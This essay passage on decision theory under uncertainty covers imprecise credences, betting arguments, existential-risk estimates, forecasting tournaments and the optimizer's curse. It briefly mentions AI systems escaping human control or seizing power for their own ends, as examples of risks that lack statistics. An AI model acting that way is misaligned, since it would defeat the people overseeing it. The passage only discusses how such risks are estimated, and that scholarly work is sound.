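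Aird thought the whole idea of cluelessness rested on the absolute distinction between risk and uncertainty, or something very like it, and he hoped to write a post that would "dissolve" the problem. The arguments in *Risk and uncertainty* are not enough to do that. Mogensen cites a good deal of research on the effects of bed nets and doesn't claim to know nothing about them. Aird would have to show either that such mixed evidence supports one number, or that a rational person must settle on one anyway.

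Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, connects cluelessness with how easily credences might change, which is closer to what Aird had in mind. He quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves on the orthodox Bayesian answer, which is to estimate every long-term effect, do the calculation and pick the best option. Greaves looked for alternatives but granted that this answer "may in the end be the correct one".

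### Acting on a range

People with imprecise credences still have to make choices, and the rules for making them have problems. One rule, which Soares criticised, is to choose the option with the highest worst-case expected value. Suppose a winning ticket pays $1 and your credence that a ticket from the unknown urn will win ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The worst-case expected value of drawing from that urn is then $0.30. Under this rule, you would choose an urn with 50 per cent winners over the unknown urn, because a draw from it has an expected value of $0.50. But you would choose the unknown urn over one with 1 per cent winners, where a draw has an expected value of $0.01.

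Many people find these choices natural, but Roser thought it hopeless to justify them. The rule does justify them, though the justification depends on the range. If you know nothing about the urn's contents, it might contain no winning tickets. The range then runs from 0 to 1, the worst expected value is zero, and the rule favours the urn with 1 per cent winners after all.

A more serious problem comes from combining bets. Say your credence that a ball will be red runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Someone offers you a ticket for $0.45 that pays $1 if the ball is red. At worst, its expected value is $0.30, an expected loss of $0.15, so you refuse. Then someone offers you a ticket at the same price that pays $1 if the ball is *not* red, and you refuse for the same reason. Together the two tickets cost $0.90 and are certain to pay $1, so you have passed up a certain gain of $0.10. A Bayesian with a single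 credence would buy at least one of them, because any credence in red is either above 0.45 or below 0.55.

Elga builds his main argument on a pair of bets like this, with a certain gain of $5. He holds that any perfectly rational person who knows both offers are coming will accept at least one. But as Mogensen points out, the worst-case rule passes this test if you know about both bets and reason backwards from the second. If you had bought the first ticket, you would buy the second to guarantee the gain, so you should buy the first. Under the rule, you miss the $0.10 only if you judge each offer alone, and missing a gain you couldn't foresee is less obviously irrational.

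The maximality rule does worse, since it allows people to refuse both bets even when they know everything in advance. Elga considers several repairs:

- People could bet according to the midpoint of their range. This means paying up to exactly $0.50 for a $1 ticket when the range is 0.3 to 0.7, which brings back the precision that the range was meant to avoid.
- Acting could narrow a person's credences. Someone unsure about the weather would then become confident of rain by putting on a rain poncho.
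- People could follow a plan, or judge whole sequences of choices. Elga objects that if someone cares only about money, accepting the second bet has the same consequences whether or not they have already refused the first.

Elga admits he has no further argument against someone who simply insists that it can be rational to refuse both bets. Isaac Levi, one of the main defenders of imprecise credences, accepted that refusing both can be rational.

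Even if Elga is right, his argument gives Aird less support than he might want. Elga argues that a rational person's credences must be precise, but he explicitly leaves open whether the same evidence can permit different ones. One person could put the chance that a virus kills more than a million people at 1 per cent and another at 30 per cent, and both could meet Elga's requirement. His argument shows at most that people should bet consistently, and the evidence may still not determine which probability they should assign.

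There are other drawbacks. Mogensen reports that the worst-case rule can require people to pay to avoid free information. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* describes inertia, in which a person with a very wide set of probability functions fails to learn. Suppose one function in the set assigns probabilities as though a coin had already landed heads a billion times. After a thousand tails in a row, that function still gives heads a probability of about 0.999999, so the top of the range has hardly moved. Excluding that function requires judging which starting points are reasonable, and a precise Bayesian has to make the same kind of judgement.

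The same work finds that the conflict between representing ambiguity and deciding well goes far beyond inertia. This is closer to the comparison of methods that the commenter on language wanted, and the results so far don't favour imprecision. *Ambiguity coherence and performance* (2025) reports that many philosophers and economists think including ambiguity in a theory of rational choice has worse drawbacks than leaving it out.

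### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King object more broadly to putting probabilities on everything. In *Radical uncertainty*, an article for the European finance network SUERF, they say the coronavirus pandemic shows why this "makes no sense". They don't regard the pandemic as a black swan, because people could imagine it beforehand and their own book had told readers to expect something like it. They also don't regard it as an unlikely outcome from a known distribution.

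Their example is a better argument for imprecise probabilities than for giving up probabilities. Anyone who expects a pandemic already judges it fairly likely. Nobody could say when it would come or how bad it would be, but Aird's reply about the new virus applies to those questions too.

Possibilities that nobody has imagined are harder to deal with, and recent writers on cluelessness discuss them under the name *unawareness*. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal* argues that even Mogensen understates our uncertainty by leaving out things about which we should be especially clueless. Soares advised leaving a credence unchanged if you have no idea which way the surprises will push it. A defender of imprecise credences can reply that having no idea is different from thinking both directions equally likely, so the range of credences should widen. If it widens far enough, the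 maximality rule may permit almost anything.

*Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2026 forum post that summarises Elga's paper, rejects the conclusion that there is "no impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action over another". Its author agrees with Elga and says the argument from unawareness relies on imprecise credences. This seems right, since people with precise credences can always say which option looks best to them. But precision gives them no evidence about things they haven't thought of, and their ranking may depend on a number they chose arbitrarily.

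### Where the two sides part

Both sides can agree that evidence comes in degrees, that we nearly always have some, and that forecasting can provide it. Tetlock found that the best forecasters could distinguish 10 to 15 levels of probability on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. This is a good reason to put numbers on events that people call unique but, as DiGiovanni points out, it doesn't show how precise those numbers should be for less familiar questions.

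Aird and DiGiovanni disagree about what to do when the evidence leaves several probabilities open. Aird, following Roser, thinks people should use their best guess, because ignoring it would waste information. DiGiovanni replies that a range preserves information that a best guess leaves out, namely that there isn't enough reason to commit to that guess.

If DiGiovanni is right, there is a difference in kind, but it is between decisions rather than between events such as dice rolls and viral outbreaks. Suppose your credence in an event ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens is a good buy at $0.20 and a bad one at $0.80, whichever number in the range you use. At $0.45 the answer depends on the number, and whether a rational person has to pick one matters only in decisions like this.

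## Probabilities of existential catastrophe

Existential catastrophes show why Bostrom and Ćirković warned against focusing only on measurable risks. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has statistics on engineered pandemics that end civilisation or on AI systems that escape human control. Anyone who accepts probabilities only where there are good records therefore can't compare the probability of an asteroid impact with the probabilities of these other catastrophes.

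In April 2020, three months after *Risk and uncertainty*, Aird published *Database of existential risk estimates*, which linked to a spreadsheet of all the numerical estimates he could find. He had noticed that people kept citing an informal 2008 survey of only 13 researchers, whose median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100. Aird believed the survey had contributed to his own change of career, and he expected people to rely just as heavily on the estimates in Toby Ord's new book, *The Precipice*.

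Aird gave many reasons to distrust the estimates he was collecting. There are no past human extinctions to learn from, many of the estimates were little more than quick guesses, and it was often hard to tell what they were estimates of. People who answer surveys about existential risks may differ from those who don't, and people who study these risks tend to be unusually worried about them. There was also little evidence about how accurate long-range forecasts are, and some evidence that experts forecast badly even a few years ahead.

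Aird still thought the estimates were likely to be better, "plausibly by a very large margin", than no estimates or words like "plausible". He hoped that seeing many of them together would stop readers from anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first number they see.

Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years suggest a reason to state probabilities as numbers rather than words. He put the chance at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from naturally arising pandemics. Someone could call all three plausible, although Ord thinks the first is a thousand times as likely as the last. Because he gave numbers, readers who disagree with him can say by how much.

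Ord wrote that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means a range of about 3 to 30 per cent. Aird's first reaction, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), was "Only a factor of 3?!" He suspected that even after a decade of research, people might not know the right order of magnitude. He also couldn't tell whether the AI figure covered only systems that seize power for their own ends or also systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner.

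The commenter MichaelStJules replied that Ord's figures are beliefs, so the factor of 3 describes how far new information might move them. The commenter didn't think it meaningful to call a single belief accurate. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events they rate at 10 per cent happen about 10 per cent of the time. But the catastrophes Ord considers are too few, too unlikely and too far off for such a test. At best, someone could test him on other questions and hope his skill carries over.

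This is a serious objection to trusting the numbers, but it doesn't make existential catastrophe a separate kind of uncertainty. A single election can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated either, although forecasters can be checked across many elections.

### Seven downsides of explicit probabilities

Even if there is no sharp line between risk and uncertainty, people might make better decisions by acting as though there were. Aird considered this in *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities*, which he posted in January 2020 under the name MichaelA. He discussed seven ways explicit probabilities can cause trouble for real people, as opposed to ideal reasoners.

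Explicit estimates take time and effort. GiveWell's researchers spend hundreds of hours a year on cost-effectiveness estimates, which Aird thought worthwhile for decisions about tens of millions of dollars. For a small purchase such as headphones, reading a few reviews is better than making an explicit estimate.

Explicit probabilities can also leave out things that people know but can't put into words. Aird retells the story of a fire lieutenant who felt uneasy and ordered his crew out of a house just before the living-room floor collapsed. They had thought they were fighting a kitchen fire, but the fire was in a basement they didn't know about. The lieutenant put his decision down to extrasensory perception until a later interview, when he worked out that the room had been hotter and quieter than a kitchen fire should have made it.

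In both examples, the probabilities would be quite well grounded if anyone worked them out. The buyer could learn a lot about headphones from a few hours of research, and intuitions like the lieutenant's are reliable only where patterns are stable and people get quick feedback. Knightian uncertainty isn't a good reason to avoid calculating in such cases, though there may be other good reasons.

Critics also say that using numbers makes people overconfident and leads them to underestimate the value of further research. Aird thought the opposite was just as possible. People who use numbers can give a wide range and calculate the value of more information, and people who trust their instincts can be overconfident too. He was also unsure whether using numbers worsens the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency for the option that looks best to be one that people have overestimated.

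The last two downsides Aird considered were anchoring and damage to reputation. Jason Schukraft of the research organisation Rethink Priorities had raised both when he argued against publishing estimates of how likely various invertebrates are to be sentient. He expected readers to anchor on the numbers and scientists to think less of the organisation. Aird concluded that only reputation gives any reason to act as if the distinction between risk and uncertainty were sharp, and then only in public. Even that was unclear, since some scientists may think less of an argument *without* numbers.

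Aird didn't claim his list was complete, and it omits an ordinary reason for sharp rules, which is that organisations find them easier to apply and harder to bend. Speed limits are useful even though danger rises smoothly with speed. A government could likewise accept that evidence comes in degrees and still set a minimum standard for the probabilities it acts on.

Chris Smith, whose example of Kyle the atheist had prompted Aird's first post on the subject, commented later that year. He argued that we are often unsure which methods of deciding work well, and that this uncertainty is itself hard to express in probabilities. Trusting one's gut or listening to experts might work better, he suggested. Aird replied that intuitions and expert opinions are evidence, which a Bayesian can use like any other. His reply shows that Bayesian reasoning can accommodate them, but not that people who try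 to reason this way will make better decisions than people who just listen to the experts.

### Where the estimates come from

The most thorough review of the methods is *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, by Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020). They collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard and rated each method for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness. No method did well on all four criteria. About 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments.

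Researchers have estimated the chance that experiments on influenza viruses will cause a global pandemic by combining the probability of a laboratory infection with that of a biosecurity failure. Two such analyses used the same model, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. This supports Aird's case against the textbook distinction, since the probability of a hazard can be extremely uncertain even when relevant statistics exist.

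Beard and colleagues also describe how David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, which they disputed could ever happen. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them think about what properties such a disease would need. In the end only one expert still called it impossible, and the group reached a reasonable degree of consensus. This is some evidence for Aird's view that people nearly always have a basis for an estimate, although experts who agree can still be wrong.

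Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, read one another's anonymous reasons and then revise their estimates. They also praise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for reporting how likely something is separately from how confident its authors are. Knight's manufacturer similarly formed an estimate and then judged how far to trust it.

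Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that better results generally take more work, and that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability. He also separated the probability of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, from the probability that its effects would be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. History offers some evidence about the first, including several near misses, but very little about how well survivors would cope. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease, but thought researchers could easily improve both.

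The dispute over Knightian uncertainty comes up directly with nuclear war. According to Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, the nuclear scholar Pavel Podvig argued that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency, so turning that frequency into a probability is meaningless. Baum answered that this was a criticism of frequentist methods, since a Bayesian doesn't need a frequency to assign a probability.

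In *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*, Scoblic (2022) took a position between the two. He thought nuclear war came close to true Knightian uncertainty, yet he suggested adjusting one estimate of its annual probability from 0.38 to 0.65 per cent. In a reply signed Peter and Josh, he explained that splitting the question into parts, such as whether NATO and Russia would first fight a conventional war, moves forecasters "closer to risk". If forecasters can move closer to risk by degrees, then risk and uncertainty lie on a continuum, as Aird described.

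### Whether governments should use them

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is a strong attack on these estimates that doesn't rely on a sharp distinction between risk and uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor write that forecasters might persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, deducing the probability from a trusted theory, or asking the sceptic to trust their track record.

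Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining the first two. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. There is no comparable record for AI. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but that this trend would reflect existing technology, while people are worried about future systems.

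Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of similar past events "a matter of degree, not kind", and they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. So they agree with Aird about the distinction. But they deny that these particular numbers are good enough for governments to use. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A restriction on releasing AI models, for example, burdens companies and users who are entitled to an explanation. Private decision-makers may still find the forecasts helpful.

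This is a better reason than reputation for setting a minimum standard in public life, because it rests on what governments owe to people who disagree. But it isn't clearly an argument against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. One commenter asked whether policies should then also help if the risk is high. The commenter also asked how, if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

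Giving a probability can also fail to communicate how serious someone thinks a risk is. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't use that label for someone whose estimate was even a hundredth as high.

### What forecasting records show

Philip Tetlock's research is the best evidence that people can forecast events that seem unique. His Good Judgment Project had more than 2,000 people estimate the probabilities of world events, and the best, whom he called superforecasters, outperformed subject experts and professional intelligence analysts. Tetlock argues that even a Greek exit from the eurozone can usefully be compared to other events, such as failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions.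 These results count against the claim that there is no basis for estimating the probability of an unprecedented event. But as Beard and colleagues note, the superforecasters did significantly worse on questions about events more than 12 months ahead, and many estimates of existential risk extend to the end of the century.

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months debating such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor report the results for human extinction from AI by 2100:

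| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and few people changed their minds despite financial incentives to persuade one another. This is good evidence that the numbers are poorly grounded, but it doesn't show whether each person should have a single credence or an imprecise one, since defenders of both views would expect disagreement when evidence is weak.

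If Narayanan and Kapoor gave any weight to either group's estimates, they would give more to the superforecasters'. More recent evidence makes it less convincing to favour general forecasting skill over expertise in AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that both groups had underestimated progress, superforecasters by more than AI experts. The experts could still be wrong about extinction, because predicting how fast AI will advance is different from predicting whether it will kill everyone.

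A forecaster's record is also a poor guide to how well they judge very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of detecting that the other forecaster is better.

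The number is so large partly because only one event in a hundred in this setup is rare enough to matter. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Overestimating rare events is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has a thousand settled questions that are much like human extinction.

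### Ranking threats and spending money

The optimizer's curse is a particular problem when people rank threats. Suppose ten threats each have a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, and a researcher is equally likely to estimate each at 3 per cent or a third of 1 per cent. The top-ranked threat will almost certainly have an estimate of 3 per cent, which is three times too high.

In June 2026, titotal simulated a more extreme version in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* The model has 100 threats, about nine in ten of which have a true probability below one in a million. The researcher's estimates are typically off by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. The threat with the highest estimate tends to be about 50,000 times less likely than estimated.

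That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The commenter dan.pandori objected that the true probabilities were too close together and the errors too large. With a wider spread of threats and smaller errors, titotal still found a typical overestimate of more than 100 times. Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model assumes there are almost no high-probability threats and gives researchers no way to learn from evidence. He added that several people had identified AI as a threat independently, often before anyone ranked it against others. The curse is real, but these are good reasons not to divide anyone's estimate by 50,000.

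A Bayesian corrects for it by moving each estimate towards what is typical of such threats, and moves it further if the estimate is less reliable. Suppose the typical threat has a probability of 1 in 100,000, threats usually fall within a factor of ten of that, and someone estimates one of them at 1 in 10. If such estimates are usually right to within a factor of about three, the corrected figure is about 1 in 60. If they are often off by a factor of 100, it is about 1 in 16,000. (This assumes that both the threats and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

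So weak evidence can change what a credence should be now, as well as making it easier to change later. This fits Aird's continuum, because the correction grows gradually as the evidence gets weaker. But the correction requires some idea of what a typical threat is like, and Smith had already objected that the data for such corrections usually don't exist.

The correction can even reverse a ranking. When titotal simulated 50 well-studied threats and 50 speculative ones, the top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. titotal says Ord shouldn't necessarily reverse that ranking, because the right adjustment depends on how reliable he thinks each estimate is.

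Donors have to decide how much to spend despite this uncertainty. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he wrote some years before posting it, NunoSempere (2026) estimates what they should pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). He estimates that $3 billion to $15 billion is available and divides this by his subjective estimate of the total risk, 7 to 30 per cent. The average result is about $5.4 million per basis point, and he thinks donors should eagerly fund anything cheaper. He would reject anything above about $3 billion per basis point, a limit based on the most that humanity could plausibly spend on such a threat.

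The lower threshold depends heavily on the total risk. With $9 billion available and a risk of 18 per cent, it is $5 million per basis point. If the risk were 0.4 per cent, the threshold would rise to $225 million, because the same money would have far less risk to remove. A project that costs $1 million per basis point is below both thresholds, so a donor can fund it without settling on a total. If it cost $100 million, the donor would have to decide which total risk to accept. A project's cost per basis point is also hard to estimate. For technical research on AI safety, NunoSempere's own estimates run from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.
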